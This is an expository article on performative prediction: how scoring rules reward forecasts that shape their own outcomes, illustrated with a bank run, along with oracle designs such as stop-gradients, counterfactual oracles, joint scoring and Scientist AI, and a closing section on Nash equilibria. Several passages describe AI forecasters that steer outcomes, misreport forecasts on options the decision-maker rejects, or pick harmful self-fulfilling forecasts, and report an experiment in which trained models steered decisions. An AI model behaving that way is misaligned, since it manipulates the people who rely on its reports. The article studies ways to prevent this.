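where G is strictly convex. On a graph, S(p, q) is the height at q of the line that touches the curve G at p. A convex curve lies above its tangent lines, which is why an inaccurate report always scores less than an accurate one when q is fixed.

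Now put f(p) in place of q and differentiate. The product rule gives g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1), and two of the terms cancel. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative there must be zero:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p) = 0

The first term is the gain from moving the report closer to the true probability. The second is the gain from making the outcome more predictable. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so if the forecaster can't gain by moving in either direction, the second must also be zero. This requires either f′(p) = 0, meaning that a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome, or g(p) = 0, meaning that p is the honest forecast with the lowest score, which is 50% for the quadratic score. If neither condition holds, a forecaster at a fixed point between 0 and 1 can gain by moving away from it.

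For the quadratic score, g(p) = 4p − 2 and g′(p) = 4, so the condition becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2)

When higher forecasts make the event more likely, the highest-scoring forecast is more extreme than the true probability. Suppose a forecast of p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.7 + (p − 0.7)/3. This map is a contraction with its fixed point at 0.7, so the honest forecast is 70%, which scores 0.58. The highest-scoring forecast is 90%, which makes the true probability 76.7% and scores about 0.607.

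Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. For any strictly proper rule and any point p* where all outcomes have positive probability, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a contraction whose only fixed point is p* but under which some other report scores higher. They start from a world in which the outcome probabilities always match the forecast. Since G is strictly convex, some other forecast p′ scores higher than p* there. They then shift the outcome probabilities slightly from the forecast toward p*. Now only p* is self-consistent, but if the shift is small enough, p′ still scores higher. They also show that such cases are typical. If f comes from a smooth random distribution that doesn't concentrate on special values, the probability that any report strictly inside the range is both optimal and self-consistent is zero.

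### The quadratic score and the bank run

Applied to the bank-run map, the quadratic score gives the following results:

| Published chance of a run | True chance | Predictability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

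The fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 score the same because the scoring rule rewards confidence equally in either direction. A forecaster limited to self-consistent forecasts would have no reason to prefer a calm day to a bank run.

Without that limit, the forecaster does have a preference. The best report on the calm side is about 3.1%, but the best report overall is 100%. Announcing that a run is certain makes one 94.6% likely. The score doesn't reward runs themselves, but 100% scores better because readers' panic can bring the chance of a run within 5.4 points of certainty, while no published figure can bring it below about 8%. The inaccuracy is modest, and a newspaper that checked only whether runs happened about as often as it forecast might not notice it.

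### How large the error can be

Let L be the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance, so f is a contraction if L is below 1. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, the condition above implies that the residual of the best report is at most L times the report's distance from 1/2, and therefore at most L/2. If f is a contraction, dividing the bound on the residual by 1 − L bounds the report's distance from the only fixed point, as in the first section.

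These bounds can be reached. Suppose L = 1/3 again, but the fixed point is 0.75. The best report is then 100%, and the true probability is 83.3%. The report is wrong by 1/6, which equals L/2, and lies 0.25 from the fixed point. Both are the largest values the bounds allow. Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations that the bounds are tight for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes, the worst inaccuracy falls because f is closer to the map that makes every forecast come true.

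The logarithmic score does better, with an error bound of about 0.22L in terms of probability instead of 0.5L. But as L approaches 1, no strictly proper rule can keep the best report near the fixed point. For example, if the fixed point is 0.8 and f nearly matches the forecast at lower values, a report close to 0 may be almost accurate and score higher because it is more extreme.

To see what happens with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear maps on forecasts over five outcomes and searched for the best report under the quadratic score. They stopped 52 searches that had not finished within two minutes. In the remaining 948, the best report was on average 0.100 from the true distribution and 0.152 from the fixed point, in Euclidean distance over all five probabilities. An error of 0.1 could mean that the forecaster overstates one outcome by 7 percentage points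 and understates another by 7.

Half of the errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138, far below the general bound in most cases. Error correlated more strongly with how uneven the fixed-point distribution was (0.41) than with how strongly the map could stretch distances (0.31). Because the maps were random, the averages show that substantial errors don't require a contrived example. But the averages don't estimate the error of any real forecaster, because the maps didn't model how people respond to forecasts.

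### Changing how the forecaster is paid

For two outcomes, the designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the residual of the best report arbitrarily small. The residual is at most L times the ratio of g to g′, so the designer needs a function G whose slope, g, is small relative to the rate at which it changes. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, and the residual is at most L/K.

This accuracy makes the stakes extremely uneven. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point when L = 1 requires K = 100. A small misreport is then penalized about 17 million times as heavily when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert this way, and that an AI trained with such a score might predict poorly near 1/2. They also prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has this problem. For a given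 L, the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

An accurate forecast can still be harmful. With K = 100, the best report on the bank-run map is about 91.5%. This report makes the true probability of a run 90.9%, so the forecast is accurate, but the bank will probably suffer a run.

For three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all maps with a given L. Forecasts over three outcomes form a triangle, and those with the same honest score lie on a contour line of G. The proof shows that some stretch of contour is nearly straight. Moving the report along this stretch lowers the score only slightly, because the slope of G keeps almost the same direction. The proof then constructs a world in which this sideways move shifts the true distribution towards higher scores, which raises the score by more than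 the move lowers it. With two outcomes there is no sideways direction. The proof establishes a minimum error of only about 0.013L when L is small, so rules that are accurate enough in practice may still exist.

A different repair is to stop paying for predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in general when forecasts affect outcomes. They propose to charge the forecaster an estimate of the inaccuracy alone. Suppose a forecast p produces n independent outcomes, and the event occurs in a share s of them. The charge is

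(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in s, so the average charge is exactly (f(p) − p)². It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, whatever the shape of f. On the bank-run map, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all have an average charge of zero. But the formula needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, which is feasible for daily traffic forecasts and much harder for a run on one particular bank.

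Boeken and colleagues also consider conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under each possible response. Suppose a large outbreak will happen unless officials impose social distancing, which always prevents one, and they impose it only if the forecast chance of an outbreak exceeds 1/2. No single forecast is correct, but it is correct to forecast an outbreak without distancing and none with it. Conditional forecasts avoid the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response.

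Ordinary scoring rules can still reward a forecaster for lying about an option that the decision-maker then rejects. Suppose a manager picks whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the manager picks the first project, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first project a 20% chance and reports the second honestly, the manager picks the second, and the expected squared error falls to about 0.19. The manager ends up with the worse project, and the false forecast is never tested because the first project doesn't go ahead.

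### Holding the outcome distribution fixed

The incentive to steer comes from the term g(p)f′(p) in the derivative of the score. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, examine forecasters and training methods that leave this term out. They treat the current outcome probability q = f(p) as given, improve p against it, and only then update q. The name "stop-gradient" comes from an instruction in machine-learning software that makes a program treat a quantity as constant when it computes a gradient. The derivative is then only

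g′(p)(f(p) − p)

If g′ is positive, this is zero exactly at the fixed points of f. Such a process can therefore stop only at a self-consistent forecast or at an end of the range.

Retraining is one way to carry this out. When q is held fixed, the best report is q, so each round of retraining replaces p with f(p), as the newspaper does in its daily correction. As before, this converges from every starting point if f is a contraction, and from nearby ones if the slope of f at the fixed point is between −1 and 1. With more than two outcomes, the slope becomes a matrix whose eigenvalues must all be below 1 in absolute value.

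Another way is to take small steps along the gradient. With step size α, the forecast moves from p to p + αg′(p)(f(p) − p). Near a fixed point p*, each step multiplies the gap by roughly 1 − αg′(p*)(1 − f′(p*)). For small α this factor is between 0 and 1 whenever f′(p*) is below 1, so a forecast that starts near p* converges to it even if f has a steep negative slope there. In the earlier example where the chance of a run is 1 − p, small steps converge to 0.5. For more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove local convergence under the stricter condition that the factor by which f can stretch distances at the fixed point is below the ratio of the lowest to the highest curvature of G there, which is 1 for the quadratic score.

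Small gradient steps on the bank-run map have the same basins of attraction as daily correction, so the starting point determines whether the forecast ends up at 0.1 or 0.9. The score no longer favours announcing that a run is certain.

A developer may implement a stop-gradient unintentionally. Suppose a system publishes a forecast, observes whether the bank run happens, and adjusts the forecast to raise its score for that outcome. The program differentiates the score with the observed outcome held fixed, so the average adjustment equals the stop-gradient step. If the developer instead uses reinforcement learning, which tries many forecasts and reinforces those that score highly, the comparison includes each forecast's effect on the outcome. Training then favours the performatively optimal report, such as 100% in the bank-run example. Treutlein and Hudson warn that the incentive to influence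 the outcome can also return indirectly, for instance if developers choose between learning algorithms by their total scores.

No-regret learning has the same property under a suitable definition of regret. Treutlein and Hudson compare the learner with a rival that knows the true probability f(p) in each round, and score both on the outcomes that the learner's forecasts produced. Under the quadratic score, the learner's expected shortfall in a round is 2(p − f(p))², so the average shortfall tends to zero exactly when the average squared residual does. The forecasts need not converge and could keep switching between 0.1 and 0.9. In the rescue example, every forecast is wrong by at least 0.3, so no learner can make the average shortfall tend to zero. If the rival were instead scored on the outcomes that its own forecasts would have produced, low regret would require performatively optimal reports.

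A prediction market can weaken the incentive to steer the outcome without removing it. Suppose the published forecast is a weighted average of many traders' reports, and each trader earns a proper score for their own report. A trader with weight w moves the published forecast by only w times the change in their report, so the steering term shrinks by the same factor. Under the quadratic score, each trader's error in equilibrium is at most wL/2. With 100 equally weighted traders and L = 1, this bound is half a percentage point. Traders who coordinated their reports could regain the lost influence.

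Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons to prefer oracles with a stop-gradient. These oracles' reports reflect their beliefs, so people can base decisions on the reports, and the oracles don't choose among fixed points in pursuit of a goal. However, rewarding self-consistent forecasts in training doesn't guarantee that an oracle will aim for them on new questions. An oracle might also still influence events in order to reach a fixed point at all. Treutlein and Hudson therefore think the safest oracles are those that predict only things they cannot influence.

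## Choosing among several self-consistent forecasts

A forecaster that ignores its own influence on the outcome may end up at any attracting fixed point. On the bank-run map, published forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally accurate, but depositors would much prefer the first. A designer who wants the better forecast therefore needs some way other than accuracy to select it, or a way to avoid the choice.

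### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

The standard of accuracy that Perdomo uses in place of a fixed point is called performative multicalibration. Each test that the designer chooses gives a case a weight c(x, p) between −1 and 1 that depends on its features x and the forecast p. If y is the outcome, the forecasts pass when the average of

c(x, p) · (y − p)

over the data they produce is close to zero for every test. If the only test is the constant 1, forecasts must match outcomes on average. If the tests include every bounded function, each forecast must equal the true probability.

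The K29 algorithm produces forecasts that pass these tests. For each candidate forecast p, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to errors from similar cases and from forecasts close to p. The total, S(p), is positive if events in those conditions have happened more often than forecast. The algorithm publishes a p at which S(p) = 0. If there is none, it publishes 1 when S is positive throughout and 0 when S is negative throughout. Whatever happens next, the new error cannot reinforce the old ones, so the accumulated error grows only as the square root of the number of forecasts and the average error shrinks towards zero. Only S has to be continuous, and the designer controls S, so people's reactions can change abruptly at any threshold. After this training, the forecaster answers each new question with a rule chosen at random from those it used during training.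 With ten tests and a million observed outcomes, Perdomo's bound puts the average error on every test below 0.013 with 95% confidence.

For yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts that pass suitable tests are also performatively stable relative to a chosen class of rival rules, but they can still be the worst possible forecasts when each rival is judged on the data it would have produced. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so that no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster that alternates at random between 50% and a figure just above it is a point too low half the time and a point too high the other half, and these errors cancel in every continuous test. Its squared loss is about 0.25, the highest any forecast could produce here, whereas a constant forecast of 0 would make the event's probability 1% and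 give a loss of 0.01.

The forecast of 0 is also wrong by one point. Its loss is lower because it makes the event predictable, and Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. Whether steering is good depends on the loss, and squared loss favours a predictable disaster over an unpredictable success. Perdomo notes that a designer could instead choose a loss that rewards particular outcomes, but would then have to decide which outcomes are good.

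### How bad a self-consistent forecast can be

The condition f(p) = p doesn't limit how harmful a fixed point can be. Suppose a charity publishes a forecast of its annual income, and its donors enjoy proving forecasters wrong, so they give £1 more than any forecast above zero. If the forecast is zero, they assume that the charity has closed and give nothing. Zero is the only self-consistent forecast, so a forecaster that minimizes its error will publish it, even though a forecast of £1 million would have been wrong by only £1. The damage is greater for a larger charity, but the errors are the same.

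People tend to assume that the world with a prediction will resemble the world without it, an intuition that *Predicting perverse donors* traces to the idea that predictions don't change behaviour much. A powerful AI might achieve its goals through strategies no human has thought of, and a purely predictive AI could bring such strategies about through people's reactions to its predictions. Whether it would do so depends on how self-confirming exotic predictions are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI can explore well enough to find the exotic ones. In the charity example, a difference of £1 is enough to make the AI choose the extreme forecast.

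### Fixed-point decision theory

If several forecasts would each come true once made, a forecaster could choose the one with the best consequences. Scott Garrabrant and other researchers developed this idea into fixed-point decision theory, a general account of rational agents.

Decision theories usually start with an agent's probabilities. This doesn't work when the probability of an event depends on the agent's own opinion, as it does for a patient whom a placebo will cure only if the patient expects it to work. In fixed-point decision theory, a belief is therefore a map b from probabilities to probabilities: b(p) is the probability the event would have if the agent adopted p. For events that the agent's opinion doesn't affect, b is constant. The agent must satisfy two constraints:

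- Its probabilities must be a fixed point, so that b(p) = p.
- Among the fixed points, it must choose one with the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the agent has at least one option. The theory also covers ordinary actions. Suppose a robot's motor switches on whenever the robot thinks the motor will probably switch on. Expecting the motor to run and expecting it to stay off are then both self-fulfilling, so choosing between them amounts to deciding whether to move.

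On the bank-run map, the agent chooses 10%. Publishing 0% would do slightly better, because the chance of a run would then be 8.1%. But an agent that knows this and publishes 0% is no longer reporting what it believes, and readers who notice may start reacting to the figure they think it believes instead.

One commenter on the theory objected that an agent might never reach a fixed point by deliberation, since Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems guarantee only that one exists. The reply was that the agent has to search the whole space or use another procedure that is sure to find a fixed point. Repeatedly applying the map often wouldn't let the agent choose among fixed points. A contraction has only one fixed point, and when a map has several, repetition stays in the basin where it began. A newspaper that published 70% yesterday could therefore find the fixed point at 10% only by searching.

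### Why the agent may never learn of the better option

To search, an agent must know the map, which it normally has to learn. Suppose it averages several hypotheses about the map, weighted by how much it trusts each one, and chooses the best fixed point of the average. It then shifts weight towards the hypotheses whose predictions were closer to what happened.

In the bank run example, suppose one hypothesis is the true map f and its rival is h(p) = (p + 0.9)/2, which moves every forecast halfway to 0.9, its only fixed point. If the rival has a weight of 10%, the weighted average of the two maps has fixed points at about 0.19, 0.51 and 0.9. The agent publishes 19%, which makes the true chance of a run 15%. The rival predicted 54%, so it loses weight, and the agent's forecasts move towards 10%.

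The lower two fixed points of the average disappear once the rival's weight exceeds about 16%. If the rival starts with a weight of 20%, the only fixed point is 0.9, so the agent has to publish 90%. At that forecast, both hypotheses predict a 90% chance of a run, so no outcome can favour one over the other and the weights never change. The agent publishes the worst forecast forever, even though it gives the true hypothesis a weight of 80%.

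The agent could escape by publishing 10% as an experiment, since the rival predicts that doing so would lead to a 50% chance of a run. But the agent's average estimate of that chance is 18%, so it would be publishing a figure it considers false, which the theory forbids.

A hypothesis that identifies a fixed point may still lose weight if the point is repelling. Suppose the agent publishes 61% on the bank-run map. A hypothesis that favours 60% predicts a chance below 61%, but the true chance is 61.2%. Near an attracting point, the same kind of hypothesis gains weight. If the agent publishes 15%, the true chance is 12.5%, which supports a hypothesis that favours 10%. Learning therefore seems to work only for attracting points, even though the repelling ones may be better.

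Suppose the chance of a run is always 1.05 times the published chance, capped at 100%. A forecast of zero is self-consistent and harmless, but it is repelling, meaning that repeated corrections move any higher forecast further from zero. A newspaper that starts at 1% and corrects its forecast every week reaches 100% after 95 weeks. If it instead published a tenth less than its honest estimate each week, its figures would fall by 5.5% a week. This policy makes the forecasts less accurate, and it stops working if readers learn of it and adjust the figures back up.

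### Is it enough to learn attracting points?

Some commenters see little wrong with an agent that can choose only among attracting points. One sketched how such an agent might find out what it controls. Suppose a robot watches two lights. One responds to the robot's expectations and the other follows a fair coin, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If the first light's response makes "on" and "off" attracting, the robot can settle on expecting "on". One light will then be on most of the time and the other about half the time, so the robot can work out which one it controls. If the response makes "on" and "off" repelling, the robot's average belief may have only one fixed point, in which case the robot has nothing to choose between.

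Another commenter argued that ordinary agents face the same problem, because an agent that never tries a strange action never learns that it would have worked. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary agent can try an action it expects to fail, but an agent bound by the fixed-point constraint cannot try a forecast it expects to be false.

The commenter also suggested looking for repelling points indirectly. If reality pushes forecasts outwards all around some region, there must be a fixed point inside, and the agent can narrow the region down. The reply was that a hypothesis that holds the agent at such a point isn't reliably rewarded for it and would eventually lose its influence. The commenter didn't see why, since a hypothesis that rules out the fixed point should make worse predictions there, but neither side gave a proof.

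For the original bank-run map, finding the attracting fixed points is enough, because the best forecast is one of them. The rival hypothesis above is a more serious problem because it can prevent attracting points from being found too. Safety researchers have mostly looked for designs that don't let the forecaster choose among self-consistent forecasts.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it. A random device occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle earns a score only on those occasions. Let ε be the probability of erasure and q₀ the chance of a bank run when the newspaper prints no forecast. Under a proper scoring rule S, the expected score for reporting p is

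ε · S(p, q₀)

The response function f doesn't appear, because f describes what happens when people read the forecast. The best report is p = q₀, however many fixed points f has.

If q₀ is 20%, the oracle reports 20%. When the newspaper prints this figure, the chance of a run becomes 15.8%, so the forecast is no longer accurate. This is an advantage for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. But when people want an accurate forecast, it is a defect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer already knows its premise is false, so the oracle has described a world other than the actual one.

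Erasure also limits training and withholds some answers from users. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, only that answer provides a training signal, and whoever asked for it can't use it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the planning world, the model that the system uses to compute its answer. Users then receive every answer, but the quality of each answer depends on how well the model represents a world without that answer.

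The method can fail if several organizations use it independently. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts from identical oracles, and each oracle has its own 1% chance of erasure. When one oracle's answer disappears, readers nearly always still see the other's. If both report p, each earns its best score when

p = 0.99 · f(p) + 0.01 · q₀

With q₀ = 20%, this equation has solutions near 0.10, 0.62 and 0.88, so there are again several self-consistent forecasts. The newspapers could prevent this by using the same random device, so that either both answers disappear or neither does.

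### Forecasters who compete

Conditional forecasts, one for each available action, let the decision-maker choose openly among the actions. But a forecaster can gain by lying about the better option, as in the earlier example of a manager choosing between two projects.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this incentive by asking at least two forecasters and rewarding each with its own proper score minus the average of the others' scores. If an action makes outcomes more predictable, every forecaster's proper score rises by the same amount, so the differences stay the same and a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than its competitors.

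The manager must also follow a suitable rule, such as believing the most favourable forecast for each project and choosing the project that looks best. The true chances of success are 50% for the first project and 25% for the second. Suppose both forecasters put the first project at 20%, so the manager picks the second. Either forecaster can then do better by reporting 50% for the first project, because the manager switches to it and the honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25, while the other's is 0.34. A forecaster who instead exaggerates the second project's chances may lead the manager to choose it, and then loses points for the exaggeration. In every equilibrium the manager chooses the better project, and all the forecasts for it are honest.

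Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, achieves this. Developers therefore shouldn't expect the right incentives to arise by accident. The guarantee doesn't cover forecasts for projects that the manager rejects, which may be dishonest. A different decision rule, which picks a project the forecasters disagree on if there is one, makes honesty the only equilibrium for every project. But it requires all forecasters to know the exact probabilities, and with slight errors it would choose projects almost at random.

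Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without it, models learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models that trained against a copy of themselves kept improving on both measures. Joint scoring also undid steering that a model had already learned. It worked best when the two competing forecasts came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off. This version reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for it.

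The theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments are small. The method also requires a decision-maker whose possible actions the forecasters can list. A central bank deciding whether to rescue a lender could use the method if the forecasts stayed confidential, but a newspaper could not, because its forecast affects the outcome through thousands of depositors who each decide separately.

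### Separating the predictor from the selector

An AI can steer events by choosing among self-consistent forecasts, without ever being wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a number moves up or down by 1 in each round. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is self-consistent. A predictor could steer the number to 20 by publishing 75% whenever it was below 20 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from zero, the number would reach 20 in about 40 rounds on average.

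Their design, called Scientist AI, separates prediction from the choice of what to publish. A predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no part of its training rewards it for the consequences of its answers. It treats publication as an intervention, so it answers questions such as "How likely is a bank run if the newspaper publishes 10%?" Each such question has one correct answer given the data, and the predictor never has to choose a fixed point. Separate software, called the scaffold, looks for a figure q that satisfies

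q = the predicted chance of a run if the newspaper publishes q

If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none are, it can choose a forecast with the smallest residual. A guardrail then withholds the chosen forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with publishing nothing. For example, suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% without a forecast, and forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-consistent. Publishing 90% would multiply the odds of a run by 36, while publishing 10% would lower them, so the scaffold would publish 10%.

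This is close to fixed-point decision theory, except that the preference for good outcomes is in code that auditors can inspect. Designers have to specify what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question and don't resolve. Their guardrail also depends on withholding a forecast being safe. If a run were 70% likely without a forecast, withholding a reassuring one could do harm, and they say such cases need separate analysis.

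To keep the predictor from favouring particular outcomes, Bengio and colleagues require its training to treat equally likely futures alike. In the example of the moving number, this means a predictor that publishes 75% at −10 must publish 25% at 10, so it cannot push the number towards 20 from both positions. It could still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They argue separately that a predictor is unlikely to become dangerous before its training is complete.

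The learning problem from fixed-point decision theory also affects the predictor. If the newspaper has only published 90%, the predictor may be unable to learn from past records what would happen at 10%. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the training data small, deliberately created cases in which predictions affect their own outcomes. They also assume that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past. They report no experiments on whether the predictor could then anticipate depositors' reactions to an unfamiliar forecast.

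### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes having the oracle report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule, so that it still influences the outcome but no longer chooses among the self-consistent answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will react to the answer. The self-consistent answers are 10%, 80% and 90%. If the oracle picks one of them, it makes a decision about the founder's future for reasons that weren't part of her question.

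A simple requirement would be that the true probability lies in the reported set C once people have read it. But the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always qualifies, and so do {0.1} and {0.9}, which have nothing in common. Heitzig therefore requires more. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, so let f(C′) be the true probability if they act on the subset C′. The reported set must contain exactly the probabilities that can arise in this way:

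C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

The empty set is a subset of every C, and f of the empty set is the probability when the oracle gives no information, so every valid answer includes this baseline. Enlarging C can only add possibilities to the right-hand side. The map is therefore monotone, and Tarski's theorem gives a smallest valid set, which the oracle reports. If the oracle's answer can't affect the outcome, this set contains only the ordinary forecast.

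The smallest set can have an awkward shape. In a numerical version of the startup example, where the baseline is 40% and ambiguous answers unsettle the founder, the set consists of everything from 10% to about 26% plus isolated points above that. Heitzig gets simpler answers by allowing only intervals. The answer is then the interval from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there, provided that higher single forecasts never lower the true probability, the response to them is continuous, and announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its members. Rounding the ends outwards, for example to two decimal places, makes the calculation finite and avoids overstating the precision.

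For the bank run, a baseline of 20% gives the interval from 10% to 20%, and a baseline of 70% gives the interval from 70% to 90%. The second interval excludes 10%, although a forecast of 10% would also come true. Heitzig defends such omissions by arguing that someone who started at the baseline and corrected honestly would never reach the other fixed points. He also offers a variant that includes all the fixed points, which here gives the interval from 10% to 90%. This variant treats them equally but gives depositors very little information. The designer, not the oracle, still has to choose between the two rules.

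Heitzig proposes his interval rule as a possible criterion for the Scientist AI scaffold, but notes that the scaffold publishes one output, whereas his rule produces a set. With a baseline of 70%, a scaffold that minimizes predicted harm would publish 10%, and the bank would probably survive. The interval rule would keep the oracle from favouring any outcome, but depositors would read that the chance of a run is between 70% and 90%, and their reaction would keep it in that range.

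## Equilibria that exist but are hard to find

A bank depositor does best to leave their money in if nobody else withdraws, and to withdraw if everybody else does. Game theory describes such situations by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs for every combination of actions. Players can randomize, so a strategy assigns a probability to each action. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. It is an equilibrium for all the depositors to leave their money in, and another for all of them to withdraw it.

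### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. One version of the proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the best-response map. This map assigns to each combination of strategies s the set B(s) of all combinations in which every player responds optimally to s. An equilibrium is a combination s that belongs to B(s). The theorem's conditions hold for these reasons:

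- Each player's strategies form a simplex, so the combinations form a compact convex set.
- B(s) is never empty, because a player's expected payoff varies continuously with the player's own strategy and so reaches a maximum.
- B(s) is convex, because expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. If two strategies are both best responses, so is any mixture of them.
- The graph of B is closed, because payoffs vary continuously with everyone's strategies. If no alternative does better at any point of a converging sequence, none does better at the limit.

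In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins £1 from the second if the coins match and loses £1 if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would rather have shown the other side. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

The theorem also follows from Brouwer's, as Papadimitriou and Piliouras note in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018). In that proof, players shift probability towards the actions that would currently pay them more:

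new probability of action a = (p(a) + g(a)) / (1 + sum of all the gains)

Here p(a) is the current probability, and g(a) is what the player would gain by switching to a, or zero if switching wouldn't help. Among the actions a player uses, at least one has a payoff no higher than the player's average, so its gain is zero. Its probability can then stay the same only if all the other gains are zero too, so that no switch helps. The fixed points of this map are therefore exactly the equilibria. But repeatedly shifting probability in this way doesn't always reach one. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the process can cycle.

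### What it means to be PPAD-complete

Neither proof gives a practical way to find an equilibrium. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and they call the class of problems with efficient methods P. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined another class, PPAD, for search problems in which a particular kind of argument guarantees a solution.

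The model problem has 2ⁿ points, each labelled with n binary digits. A short program computes the point before and the point after any given point, if they exist, so the points form separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another point where a path starts or stops. There must be one, because the given path has finitely many points and cannot run back into itself. But following the path to its end may take nearly 2ⁿ steps. With n = 100 and a billion steps per second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

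A problem belongs to PPAD if it can be translated efficiently into the End-of-the-Line problem. Finding an almost fixed point for Brouwer's theorem belongs to the class because Sperner's lemma can be proved by following a path from cell to cell. In a triangle divided into smaller triangular cells, the path enters through an outer edge whose ends have two particular colours, leaves each cell through another edge with the same two colours, and can stop inside only at a cell with all three colours.

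A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it. In 2006 computer scientists proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even in two-player games. A method that efficiently finds equilibria in all two-player games could therefore also be used to find approximate Brouwer fixed points efficiently. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

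PPAD-completeness describes the difficulty of the hardest games. Efficient methods exist for many others, including two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities may be irrational numbers, so the PPAD-completeness result for those games is about finding approximate equilibria.

Economists often reply that players don't need an algorithm, because experience will eventually lead them to an equilibrium. If players always reached one in a reasonable number of steps, by rules that a computer could simulate efficiently, the simulation would be an efficient way to find equilibria. But PPAD-completeness doesn't rule out players reaching an equilibrium by simple steps after an astronomically long time. Other theorems address whether they reach one at all.

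### When players don't use each other's payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Most familiar rules are uncoupled, including moving towards a best response. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

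One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each of whom shows heads or tails and earns 1 for differing from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three show heads half the time. If player 3's reward for showing heads when player 1 shows tails rises to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability of heads rises to 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, because only that probability leaves player 3 indifferent between heads and tails. The other two players stay at 50%.

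In the altered game, player 1's rule must stop at 52.4%. But player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled rule must also stop at 52.4% in the original game whenever the others are at 50%. The same argument applies to every value near 50%, so the rule doesn't move player 1 back towards the equilibrium while the others are at 50%. The same is true for players 2 and 3.

The matrix that records how each player's rate of change responds to each of the three probabilities has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. For nearby strategies to return to equilibrium exponentially, every eigenvalue would need a negative real part, which would make the sum negative. The rule therefore cannot converge in this way.

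The theorem covers deterministic rules that run in continuous time, vary smoothly with the strategies and use no memory beyond the current state. It also requires the exponential return just described. A rule can succeed in special families of games where a player's own payoffs determine the others', as in two-player zero-sum games.

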